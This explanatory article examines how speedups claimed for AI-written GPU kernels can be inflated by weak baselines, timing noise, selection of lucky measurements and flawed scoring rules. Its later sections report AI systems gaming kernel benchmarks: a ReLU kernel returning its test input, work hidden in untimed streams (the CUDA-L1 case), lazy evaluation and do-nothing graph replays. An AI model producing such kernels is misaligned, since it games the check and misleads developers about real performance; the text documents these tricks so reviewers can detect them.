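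KernelBench timed its PyTorch baseline with TF32 off. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that setting. The team, at Meta, asked seven models to write CUDA kernels for KernelBench's 250 problems, leaving out three whose correct answer is always zero. Each model made five attempts at each problem without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. The team then changed the scoring by switching TF32 on in the baseline and adding hidden tests with different input values, which exposed tricks such as a ReLU kernel that returned its all-positive test input unchanged.

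The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43× under the old rules but 0.88× under the new ones, meaning its kernels then typically took about 14% longer than PyTorch. The other six models scored between 0.47× and 0.80× under the new rules. No model averaged above 1× on any of KernelBench's three levels, which cover single operations, chains of operations and whole neural networks.

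These averages include kernels that nobody would use. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and a user could keep PyTorch for the rest. *KernelOPT* (2026), which describes an optimising agent, allows for this by counting a problem as 1× when the agent falls back on compiled PyTorch. Both conventions are reasonable, but the second is closer to the speedup a user would get in practice.

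Most of the drop in GPT-5.5's speedup came from changing the baseline. On Level 2, which consists of chains of operations, switching on TF32 in the baseline cut the speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×. On Level 1, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37× to 1.17×, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios such as speedups, TF32 accounts for about 95% of the drop on Level 2 and 60% on Level 1.

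The two changes mostly affected different problems:

| Level | TF32 only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 single operations) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 2 (100 chains of operations) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3 (50 whole networks) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

A problem counts under TF32 if at least one of the seven models lost half its speedup on it, and it counts under the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel newly failed. The table therefore overstates how often any single model fails the hidden tests. The pattern still makes sense, because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplication and convolution, which dominate many of the longer programs, while shortcuts based on input values are easiest in simple operations.

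### Whether the TF32 correction is fair

The correction may instead unfairly favour the baseline. Two cases in the paper suggest that the generated kernels ran with TF32 off while the baseline had it on.

In one case, GPT-5.5 left a matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library and merged the four steps that follow it. The result scored 0.21×, which Zhang and colleagues blame on a less efficient merged kernel. They put the multiplication at about 0.8 milliseconds in PyTorch and the other steps at 0.15 milliseconds in total, so the new version must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds. Merging four short steps badly is unlikely to add 3.5 milliseconds, but running the multiplication without Tensor Cores could. In the other case, Gemini 3 Flash stored a network's weights in a different layout, relied on the same kind of library multiplication and scored 0.26×. Zhang and colleagues blame that result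 mainly on the time spent copying weights. They concede that their baseline penalises models that hand the multiplication to Nvidia's library.

If the settings did differ, part of the fall to 0.88× is due to the settings rather than the quality of the kernels, because a user who switches on TF32 gets it for both programs. A kernel that keeps full float32 precision also computes more exactly than a TF32 baseline, and some scientific users need that precision. A fair comparison uses the same precision for both programs and states it along with the speedup.

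BF16 comes closer to such a comparison, since PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for it without any special setting. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in BF16 with newly generated kernels. GPT-5.5 reached 0.90× on Level 1, 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3, or about 1.18× over all the problems it solved. It also solved fewer problems, with 84.5% correct on Level 2 compared with 99.0% before. The speedup is higher because Tensor Cores multiply BF16 numbers twice as fast as TF32 ones, but memory is no faster. Moving data therefore takes a larger share of the running time, and merged kernels are best at reducing data movement.

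The models in the study were also weaker than a modern optimising agent because they could not compile, time and revise their code. The team evaluated them in May 2026, so the results don't cover later models. Agarwal and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, on the first 60 single operations in BF16, excluding four with an unreliable correctness check. They verified speedups on 22 of the remaining 56, with a median of 1.235×, using the fastest of three versions of PyTorch as the baseline. This supports the view that models produce real but moderate gains on a minority of well-tuned operations.

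### Default, compiled and expert baselines

Zhang and colleagues compared against default PyTorch, partly because compilation fails on some programs. They acknowledge that a compiled baseline would be harder to beat on the longer problems. *KernelOPT* reports that compiling alone made PyTorch 1.22×, 1.56× and 1.43× faster on the three levels, so an agent that only matched the compiler could report average speedups of that size over default PyTorch.

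The difference can be larger on particular operations. Agarwal and colleagues found that compiling cut the time PyTorch took to look up entries in a table, a common step in recommender systems, from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A new kernel three times as fast as default PyTorch would still be slower than the compiled version. A compiled baseline also filters out trivial changes, because those that slightly beat default PyTorch usually don't beat the compiler, according to *Dr. Kernel* (2026).

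Compiling delays the first run, so *Deep Learning Compilers* reports the time of the first call separately from later ones. It also uses the same precision setting for the default and compiled versions, so that any speedup comes from the compiler and not from a less precise number format. Default PyTorch may be the fair baseline for a program that runs once, but it rarely is for a server that runs the same model all day.

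Neither version shows how the new code compares with the best existing code. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 benchmarks, of which only ten use expert-written code as a baseline. The others use plain sequential code or standard libraries.

In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters. They had agents optimise kernels for Arm CPUs and compared the results with expert code from four sources. The table gives the geometric mean speedups for one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The middle column comes from dividing the published averages.

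| Source of the expert code | Speedup over the compiler's best automatic version | Speedup over the expert code |
|---|---|---|
| SIMD Loops, Arm's example programs | 3.3× | 1.56× |
| ncnn, a library for image models | 11× | 2.57× |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models | 14× | 1.78× |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned kernels | 20× | 0.70× |

The group of kernels with the largest average speedup over the compiler is also the only group that is slower than expert code on average. The "20× faster" code takes about 1.4 times as long as KleidiAI. The average is rough because the group has only six kernels, but none of the 14 agent setups that Huang and colleagues tested matched KleidiAI on average.

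*EdgeKernelBench* (2026) reports a similar result for TensorRT, Nvidia's engine for running trained models. At best, 43.2% of the programs that AI models wrote in a single attempt beat TensorRT on simple tasks. The figure fell to 5.3% on intermediate tasks and to zero on the hardest.

### What the speedup costs in memory

Code can often run faster by using more memory, for instance by keeping a second copy of the data in a more convenient layout. GPU memory is limited, so a faster kernel that uses more of it can make the whole system slower. Suppose a server handles requests in groups of ten and each group takes 100 milliseconds, which gives 100 requests per second. A new kernel cuts the time to 80 milliseconds but uses so much memory that only seven requests fit in a group. If the smaller group also takes 80 milliseconds, the server handles 87.5 requests per second.

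Zhang and colleagues measured peak memory for every kernel and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more than PyTorch. The share that used less was 82% for single operations but only 36% for whole networks. There is not always a trade-off between speed and memory. One GPT-5.5 kernel merged seven steps of an activation function into a single pass, ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and used 0.48 times the memory. The Gemini kernel with the rearranged weights used 1.81 times the memory and was also slower.

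PyTorch can report peak memory after a single run, so any claim about a GPU kernel could include that figure. But it covers only the memory a program reserves. The amount of data the program moves has more to do with speed, and measuring it takes a separate profiling tool.

### How much of the program gets faster

A user runs a whole program, and the optimised kernel may be a small part of it. Suppose the kernel takes up a fraction f of the original running time and someone makes it s times as fast. The rest of the program still takes 1 − f and the kernel now takes f/s, so

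overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. The overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes.

Amdahl's law offers a quick way to check whether a developer's figures are consistent. *AgenticCANN* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. It reports that normalisation took about 11% of a language model's running time, that the new kernels were up to 6.65 times as fast, and that replacing all the normalisation kernels would cut the total time by an estimated 8–10%. Making 11% of the running time 6.65 times as fast would save 9.3% of the total, so the estimate is plausible, although 6.65× is the best case. The same kernels could not make the whole model 1.4× faster, because even eliminating the normalisation time entirely would give a speedup of only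 1.12×.

Reviewers can also use the reported speedups to work out what share of the original running time the kernel must have taken. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports a kernel that was about 1.36 times as fast when tested alone and raised a DeepSeek model's throughput by 1.85–3.00%. If both figures are right, the kernel took up roughly 7–11% of the original running time, which reviewers can check against a profile of the old program. This calculation may not hold for a kernel that also saves memory, because the server may then handle more requests at once and gain more than Amdahl's law predicts.

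Agarwal and colleagues measured f for seven workloads. They sorted GPU operations by name into those that already run on expert-tuned libraries, mainly matrix multiplication, attention and convolution, and those that a new kernel could plausibly improve, such as normalisation and table lookups. They call the second group addressable. The last two columns below come from applying Amdahl's law to the shares they measured.

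| Workload | Addressable share of running time | Overall speedup if that share runs 2× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, inference | 8.9% | 1.05× | 1.10× |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% | 1.09× | 1.19× |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, inference | 16.8% | 1.09× | 1.20× |
| Recommender, training | 41.9% | 1.27× | 1.72× |
| Image classifier, inference | 46.1% | 1.30× | 1.86× |
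| Image classifier, training | 55.3% | 1.38× | 2.24× |
| Recommender, inference | 58.2% | 1.41× | 2.39× |

The first three rows are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Even infinitely fast new kernels would speed them up by only 1.10× to 1.20×. Agarwal and colleagues expect much smaller gains, a 1.3–2.5% reduction in running time, because agents beat the baseline on only some operations and by modest amounts. If their win rate (22 of 56) and median speedup (1.235×) for single operations apply, the same formula gives only about half that reduction. For recommender inference they project an 8.6% reduction, based on 12 problems they wrote for that field. The model won on five of these, with a median speedup of 1.552×.

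An average over kernels can account for this by giving more weight to kernels that matter more in production, as *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) does.

The transformer ceilings depend on the assumption that nobody will improve on the existing matrix multiplication and attention kernels. Agarwal and colleagues measured on one type of GPU with one batch size per workload, and the shares of running time would change on other hardware. Huang and colleagues report that agent-written kernels made two language models process their prompts 1.3–1.6 times as fast as llama.cpp's fast path on Arm CPUs. By Amdahl's law, the code those kernels replaced must have taken at least 23–38% of the running time. The ceilings of 1.10× to 1.20× therefore apply to transformers on GPUs with well-tuned libraries, and a reviewer working with a different setup needs a new profile.

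### Kernels inside complete models

An estimate from Amdahl's law holds only if the new kernel works as well inside the program as it did on its own. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting agent-written kernels into 11 complete models and running real workloads. The baseline was the code already running in production systems such as vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Five agents spent 6,900 agent-hours on the task.

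When the team tested the kernels separately, four of the five agents had geometric mean speedups of 1.6× to 6.6×, depending on the agent and the size of the task. Inside complete models, the agents' averages fell to between 0.96× and 1.25×.

Even that range is generous, because it covers only models that still ran correctly after the team had removed faulty kernels. Each agent submitted two sets of kernels for each of the 11 models, and only 22 of the 110 sets worked unchanged. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on input sizes that had not come up when the kernels ran alone. In other cases, the kernels passed every separate test but still ruined the model's output. For example, one image generator produced only texture.

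Kernels also interfered with one another. Of 71 large components that had beaten the production code when tested separately, 26 gave wrong results once the smaller kernels inside them were also agent-written. The speedup for one component of YOLOv10, a model that finds objects in images, fell from 30.3× to 7.2×. Multiplying or averaging separate kernel speedups can therefore overstate the overall gain, even when each speedup is correct.

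The separate tests also ranked the wrong agent first. On the largest components, Claude Code averaged a 4.74× speedup and KDA, a more elaborate system built on the same Claude model, averaged 3.05×. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six. In the models where their kernels worked, their overall speedups were close, at 1.13× and 1.09×.

Gains were largest where the new kernels accounted for most of the running time, with speedups of up to 2.2× for YOLOv10 and 1.7× for OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures. For serving language models, the result was within 6% of the production code. Oliaro and colleagues also found that new releases of the production software changed their baseline for the median model by 1–9% over four months. A language-model speedup of a few per cent may therefore be out of date by the time a reader sees it, unless the developer names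 the exact baseline version and repeats the comparison with the current one.

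## Timing the code: noise, repetition and replay on other machines

A speedup that passes the hardware calculation and has a fair baseline still depends on two measured times, and both contain errors. Repeating the measurement reduces random errors but not errors that push every run in the same direction, which the tester has to remove by changing how the program runs.

### A timing protocol

Lin and colleagues describe the timing settings of SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's kernel benchmark, in enough detail for others to follow. They skip only the last step in the table.

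| Step | Error it removes | SOL-ExecBench setting |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code untimed first | One-off costs such as compiling and reserving memory | 10 warm-up runs |
| Wait for the GPU to finish | A timer that stops before the work is done | Timestamps recorded on the GPU (CUDA events) |
| Fix the clock speed | Speed changes as the chip heats up or draws more power | 1,500 MHz on the B200 |
| Clear the cache | Data left in fast memory by the previous run | Overwrite 256 MB before every timed run |
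| Supply fresh inputs | Changes that earlier runs made to the data | New copies at new addresses |
| Run nothing else on the chip | Competition for the hardware | One program at a time per GPU |
| Repeat | Random variation | 50 timed runs in each of 3 trials |
| Alternate the old and new versions | Slow drift in the machine's speed | None; the harness times the reference separately |

Failing to wait for the GPU to finish can cause the largest timing errors. The main processor hands a kernel to the GPU and moves on without waiting, so a timer that stops at that moment measures only the handover. If the kernel needs 5 milliseconds and the handover takes 10 microseconds, the kernel appears 500 times too fast. CUDA events avoid this because they are markers in the GPU's work queue, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each one. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also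 makes the main processor wait for the GPU before and after every timed call.

Each timed run needs a fresh copy of the input if the program modifies it. A routine that sorts a list in place has to sort the whole list on its first run, but on the second run the list is already in order and there may be much less to do.

Some of these settings make timings more repeatable but less like real use. The harness clears the cache, but in a neural network one kernel often runs straight after another, so its input may still be there. Fixing the clock speed can also change the speedup. A lower clock speed slows a kernel limited by arithmetic but hardly affects one limited by memory, so the ratio between their times at 1,500 MHz may not hold at the speed the chip reaches in production. A company deciding whether to install a kernel should therefore also time both versions inside its own service.

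### Kernels that run for microseconds

The time needed to start a kernel distorts the speedups measured on very short tasks, such as many in the original KernelBench. Suppose starting the kernel took 10 of the 13 microseconds in the original ReLU task. A new kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 11.5 microseconds and score only 1.13×. On the enlarged version of the task, the same kernel would score almost exactly 2×.

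Startup time can also exaggerate a speedup. Suppose a program runs five operations in a row, and each takes 10 microseconds to start and 3 to run, for a total of 65. A single merged kernel that takes 10 microseconds to start and the same 15 to run finishes in 25, a 2.6× speedup even though none of the work itself got faster. With 100 times as much work, the speedup falls to 1.03×. Users with the smaller inputs would still get the 2.6× speedup, so testers should use the input sizes that the user will run.

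When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the shortest KernelBench tasks, it also shrank those that took over 15 milliseconds, so that the whole suite would still run quickly.

### Why careful timing can still mislead

Averaging SOL-ExecBench's 150 timed runs reduces only the noise that is independent from run to run. If each run had 2% random noise of this kind, the average would typically be off by only 0.16% (2%/√150). But a condition that affects all the runs, such as where the compiled code happens to sit in memory, can cause an error that more runs won't reduce.

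In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues showed that an apparently harmless detail of the set-up can favour one of the two versions being compared and lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They call this measurement bias. One such detail is the link order, the order in which a build tool joins compiled files into a program. Another is the size of the environment, a block of text settings that a Unix system copies into a program's memory when the program starts. A longer user name or folder path is enough to change this size. Changing either detail can move code or data to different addresses, where the processor may handle them faster or slower.

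Mytkowicz and colleagues found this bias on all three processor designs they tested, with both compilers, and in every C program in the SPEC CPU2006 suite. They also surveyed 133 recent papers, and none of those with experimental results addressed the bias adequately. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, cite a median reported speedup of only 10% across 88 of those papers and say that the bias can easily obscure such a gain. The original experiments used C programs and processor designs from the 2000s, so the effect may be larger or smaller on current chips, and GPU kernels may behave differently.

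This problem can affect any optimisation, because any edit to a program can move the rest of its code. Part of a measured gain may then come from a lucky layout that the next unrelated edit could undo. Mytkowicz and colleagues propose timing both versions under many randomly varied set-ups and averaging the results. The measurements vary more, because they now include variation that a fixed set-up hides, but the average no longer depends on one arbitrary layout.

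Testers can't repeat everything, so they have to choose between more builds, more starts of the program and more runs within each start. Jones and Kalibera (2016), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, a talk on their 2013 paper, advise repeating most at the level where most of the uncertainty arises. Suppose a program's average time varies by 2% from one start to the next, and single runs vary by a further 1% within a start. The typical error of the overall average is then

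error = √(2²/starts + 1²/(starts × runs per start)) %

Timing 1,000 runs from one start gives an error of 2.0%, while timing ten runs from each of ten starts reduces the error to 0.64% with a tenth as many runs in total. A harness that reports thousands of runs from a single start may therefore be less precise than the number of runs suggests.

### A confidence interval for a speedup

A speedup is a ratio of two running times, each measured with some uncertainty, so it needs its own margin of error. Kalibera and Jones examined 122 programming-language and systems papers from 2011 and found that 65 reported a ratio of running times, but only three gave the ratio's uncertainty. Kalibera and Jones recommend statements of the form "5.5% ± 2.5%, with 95% confidence".

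The calculation is short if the tester alternated the two versions. In this invented dataset, each time is the average from one fresh start, and the two versions in each pair ran one right after the other.

| Pair | Old version (ms) | New version (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 1.053 |
| 2 | 102 | 96 | 1.063 |
| 3 | 103 | 99 | 1.040 |
| 4 | 105 | 100 | 1.050 |
| 5 | 108 | 102 | 1.059 |
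| 6 | 110 | 106 | 1.038 |

1. The mean of the six speedups is 1.050.
2. Their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean, is 0.0098.
3. Dividing by √6 gives the standard error of the mean, 0.0040.
4. For six values, statistical tables give a multiplier of 2.57 for 95% confidence, so the margin is 2.57 × 0.0040 = 0.010.

The result is a speedup of 1.05× ± 0.01. If the speedups are large or vary widely, the tester should do the same calculation on the logarithms of the speedups and convert the result back, which gives a geometric mean. Here both methods give an interval from 1.04× to 1.06×.

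Both versions slowed down by about a tenth during the test, possibly because the chip was heating up. Alternating them kept most of that drift out of the ratio. A tester who took the old version's times from the first three pairs and the new version's from the last three would have measured 0.99×, a slight slowdown, while one who did the reverse would have measured 1.11×.

When the two sets of timings aren't paired, Kalibera and Jones use either Fieller's theorem, a formula for the ratio of two uncertain averages, or the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the measured times at random and records how much the ratio varies. If a tester ignored the pairing in this dataset, Fieller's theorem would give an interval from just under 1.00× to 1.10×, so the tester couldn't rule out from the same twelve timings that the new version is no faster.

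### Selecting the luckiest measurement

A confidence interval from the original timings is invalid if an agent used those timings to choose the winner. Suppose the agent produces many candidates that are all exactly as fast as the baseline, and the harness times each with 2% noise. Some will look faster by luck, and the agent will keep the one that looks fastest. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest measured time among 100 candidates will be on average 2.5 standard deviations below the true time, and the lowest among 1,000 will be 3.2 below.

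| Candidates timed | Average apparent gain of the fastest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 25,600 | about 8% |

The last row uses the search size of an earlier project, cited by Khan and colleagues, that ran 25,600 evaluations on H100 GPUs to optimise one kernel. Lucky timings can also misdirect a search while it is still running. The search method that Khan and colleagues use chooses which kernel to modify next partly by the best speedup measured among each kernel's earlier modifications, so one lucky timing can lead it to spend more effort on modifying the same kernel.

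When some candidates really are faster, picking the fastest one still exaggerates its speedup, but by a smaller share. If the true gains of 1,000 candidates vary by 2% around zero and the noise is also 2%, the winner will appear about 9% faster but will really be about 4.6% faster. If the true gains vary by 10%, noise accounts for only about 4% of the winner's apparent gain. This exaggeration therefore matters most for agents working on code that engineers have already tuned, where only a few per cent can still be gained.

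The remedy is to time the winner again and report only the new result. A candidate that won by luck, with no real gain, will average 1× in the new timings. Re-timing the ten best candidates and reporting the best of those would select for luck a second time and bring back an error of about 3%. The new timings should also include a fresh build with a different link order, because rerunning the same compiled program keeps any lucky memory layout.

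Rebuilding and timing the winning candidate repeatedly takes little time compared with the search. Khan and colleagues needed 153 seconds on average to evaluate one CUDA kernel, mostly for compiling. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would occupy a GPU for about 42 hours, and building and timing the winner another 20 times would take 51 minutes.

The agent in *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) submits up to five patches and keeps the one with the best measured speedup. On one task it kept its fourth patch, at 5.87×, over its fifth, at 5.85×, although timing noise could easily produce a difference of 0.3%. But this choice could not inflate the published scores, because the team evaluated the final patches separately, on a different type of cloud machine.

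### Replaying 740 patches on four types of machine

Fresh timings on the original machine don't show whether a gain carries over to other hardware. The largest test of this so far is *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, which Chen, Sun and colleagues published in July 2026. They examined three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, that ask agents to speed up code in open-source projects such as NumPy and pandas. Each task compares the agent's result with a reference patch, which is the improvement that the project's own developers made. If that patch isn't reliably faster than the old code, nobody can judge an agent on the task.

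The team replayed all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. Every machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The team ran three rounds on each type, which makes twelve replays per patch, and applied the rule that each benchmark's designers had used to admit the task:

- On GSO, every selected test must run at least 1.2× as fast as before, or 1.1× for some tasks with few tests.
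- On SWE-Perf, a statistical test on 20 repetitions must support a gain of more than 5%.
- On SWE-fficiency, the average time saved must exceed twice the standard deviation of the new version's times.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Usable result in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the old code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
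| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Only 8% of SWE-Perf's patches passed every time, compared with 38% of GSO's and 83% of SWE-fficiency's. SWE-Perf did worst because its gains were tiny, even though its timings were the least noisy. The typical SWE-Perf patch changed the running time by 0.03%, and the variation between replays was about 43 times as large. On the other two benchmarks, the typical patch more than halved the running time, and the variation was 4% to 7% of the effect.

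Chen and colleagues trace this to the design of SWE-Perf. Its designers timed the projects' existing unit tests, which mostly exist to catch bugs and may hardly use the optimised code, and they accepted gains just above 5%. The other two benchmarks use workloads meant to measure speed. Selection may also have contributed, because a 5% threshold admits patches that were timed as faster by chance, just as an agent keeps candidates that were.

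The SWE-Perf patches may be better than the 0.03% suggests. That figure is the gain still supported by the benchmark's statistical test, a more conservative measure than the difference in average times used in the other two columns. 48 of the patches also beat the old code in all twelve replays. If the replays were independent, a patch with no effect would do that by luck about once in 4,096 tries. Many of the 48 are probably real improvements too small for the benchmark to measure reliably.

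GSO's count is low for a different reason. Its patches have large effects, and 91 of the 102 were always faster, but each must keep every selected test above the threshold in every replay. A task with a 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all of twelve independent replays only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing standard may exclude usable tasks. Only six patches failed to give a usable result, mostly because of missing files or packages, though one GSO patch failed because it used processor instructions that not every machine supports.

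All three benchmarks measure CPUs, so these figures are weak evidence of how much speedups vary between GPUs. GPU kernels are often tuned to one chip, so their speedups may carry over less well to others. The Sakana ResNet kernel, for example, lost most of its advantage on a consumer card.

### How scoring rules reorder the agents

A benchmark's designers must also combine hundreds of speedups into one score, and their method can matter as much as the timings. GSO's score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and about as fast as the reference patch. Deng and colleagues give the threshold as 95% of the reference speedup. A patch just below it counts as a failure, so a few per cent of noise can determine whether a patch passes.

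For each task, SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup, counting ratios below 0.001 as 0.001. It then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. This mean is very sensitive to low values. An agent that matched the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks and scored 0.001 on the other would get 498/(497 + 1,000) = 0.33, compared with 1 for matching it on all 498.

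A low ratio can come from an incorrect patch rather than slow code. Such a patch counts as no change, so its ratio is one divided by the reference speedup. It adds 2 to the sum of reciprocals if the developers made the code twice as fast, but 100 if they made it 100 times as fast. For this reason, Deng and colleagues reported their results on both benchmarks using GSO's rule.

Chen and colleagues compared eight models that appear on both leaderboards, each running in the same agent software. The order of 9 of the 28 pairs differs between the leaderboards. The last column shows the SWE-fficiency ranking after the team raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, which limits how much any one task can lower a model's score.

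| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with minimum ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With that one change, the two benchmarks disagree on only 3 of the 28 pairs. Under the official rule, the ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines a model's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounts for a third of that sum. Without that task, the model's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

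The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues say, and a harsh penalty may suit a user for whom one failure is very serious. The scoring rule accounts for only part of the disagreement. When the team scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, 6 of the 28 pairs still differed from the GSO leaderboard. Anyone choosing an agent should look at its results on separate tasks and apply a rule that reflects how serious a failure would be for them. The ranks date from April 2026, and newer models have since come out.

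### How large a gain to believe

SWE-fficiency tests whether each reference patch's gain is more than twice the standard deviation. This also works as a general rule if the reviewer uses the standard deviation between replays instead of between runs. A candidate with no real gain would pass about 2% of the time on one fresh measurement. If nobody has re-timed the winner of a search, its gain should be at least four standard deviations, because the luckiest of 1,000 candidates with no real gain would pass that test only about 3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2% of the running time, a re-timed gain must exceed 4% and one taken straight from the search must exceed 8%. The typical GSO and SWE-fficiency patches pass both tests easily, while the typical SWE-Perf patch fails both.

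Reviewers need more replays to detect smaller gains. An industrial researcher told Kalibera and Jones that he looked for differences of about 10% in new work, but for slowdowns as small as 1% when checking existing software. Averaging n independent replays divides the variation by √n, so at 2% variation it takes 16 replays to bring the threshold down from 4% to 1%. However, averaging over different machines can hide a slowdown on one of them, so a company that runs only one type of server should apply the rule only to replays on that type.

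## Work hidden from the timer

A program can pass every correctness check and still have a false measured running time if it does the work before the clock starts or after it stops. Repeating the measurement or changing machines doesn't help, because the work falls outside the timed period each time.

The timer can miss work in four common ways. The work may run in a queue or thread that the harness doesn't time, or not run until something reads the result. The program may also save an answer from an earlier call and return it again, or change the function that reports the time. AI systems that write GPU kernels have done all four, perhaps sometimes by accident.

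### Work in an unrecorded queue

A GPU can work through several task queues, which CUDA calls streams, at the same time. The start and end markers that time a kernel sit in one stream, and each marker records only the time at which the GPU reaches it in that stream.

KernelBench's original harness put both markers in the main stream. If a program sends 5 milliseconds of work to a second stream, the following happens:

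1. The GPU passes the start marker in the main stream.
2. The program puts its work in the second stream, and the GPU starts on it.
3. The GPU finds nothing more to do in the main stream and passes the end marker, perhaps 0.01 milliseconds after the start.
4. The harness waits about 5 milliseconds for the whole GPU to finish.
5. The harness finds a complete and correct output and reports a time of 0.01 milliseconds.

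Work may be hidden from the timer if the reported time hardly changes when the input gets much larger, or if the test takes far longer than the sum of its reported times. To check, a reviewer can make the harness wait for every stream to finish before it records the end marker. If the time then jumps, say from 0.01 to 5 milliseconds, the speedup was false.

Threads on the main processor can cause the same error. A function can hand its job to a background thread and return at once, which stops the timer before the job is finished. Waiting for the GPU may not be enough, because the thread may not have sent it any work yet. SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's kernel benchmark, therefore also monitors the number of active threads.

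Streams can also produce real speedups. If two independent jobs each take 3 milliseconds and need half the chip, running them in two streams takes 3 milliseconds instead of 6. In its 2025 study, METR discarded 17 kernels that used streams because its harness could not time them. It had not shown that their speedups were false.

One SOL-ExecBench submission did no work during its timed runs, which could easily have been an accident. The kernel used a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that a program can replay with little startup time. Lin and colleagues explain that PyTorch records the sequence in a separate stream, and the submission did not pass that stream to the kernel. The kernel therefore ran once during the recording and filled the output memory, but the recording stayed empty. Each timed replay did nothing, and the right answer was still in memory from the earlier run.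 The same happens with the do-nothing kernels that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists among common exploits. Overwriting the output memory before a timed run exposes both problems.

### The 18× average of CUDA-L1

In July 2025 the DeepReinforce team announced CUDA-L1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to speed up KernelBench's 250 tasks. The original abstract, preserved on the paper's Hugging Face page, claimed an average speedup of 17.7× and a maximum of 449×.

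*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) now reports that 82 of the 250 generated implementations (32.8%) ran work in streams that the harness did not time, which led to an apparent average speedup of 18× across all 250. DeepReinforce's project page for the paper (2025) calls those speedups "entirely fake". The corrected average for all 250 is 3.12×. If the other 168 implementations also averaged 3.12×, the apparent speedups of the 82 must have averaged nearly 50×.

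The paper describes a harness that runs each candidate for 30 minutes, alternates it with the reference in random order, and repeats the test on a second GPU if the speedup exceeds 3×. These careful steps cannot expose the stream loophole, because a second GPU of the same type will repeat the false time almost exactly. Li and colleagues say that changing the prompt was not enough and that the harness had to wait for all streams.

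The developers say they found the loophole during initial training, but the published abstract reported an average speedup close to 18×, so the false results had apparently reached the paper. On the Hugging Face page, an outside user reports that a group had tested some of the kernels and found untimed streams, weak baselines, and kernels whose results were correct during warm-up but wrong afterwards. The user also tested five tasks chosen at random. After correcting the timing and removing standard PyTorch settings that only the new code had used, the user measured speedups below 1.5× on all five. The developers replied that they had fixed the synchronisation and added stronger baselines.

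### Results that don't exist until somebody reads them

Lin and colleagues also found lazy evaluation in SOL-ExecBench submissions. A lazy function returns an object that stands for the result, but does the arithmetic only when other code reads the values. In a benchmark, the first code to read them is often the correctness check, which runs after the timer has stopped. The check triggers the calculation, gets the right numbers and records a pass.

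A reviewer may notice that the correctness check takes much longer than usual, or that the function returns something other than a plain PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers). The SOL-ExecBench harness rejects any object that isn't a plain tensor. Outside PyTorch, a tester can read every value in the result, for instance by adding them all up, before stopping the clock. Reading only the first value may not be enough, because some lazy objects calculate only the part requested.

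Lazy evaluation is also a normal feature of some programming languages and data-analysis libraries. If a program prepares a table of a million rows and the user looks at 20, a lazy version may avoid nearly all the work. A fair test therefore reads as much of the output as a real user would.

### What remained of CUDA-L1's speedup

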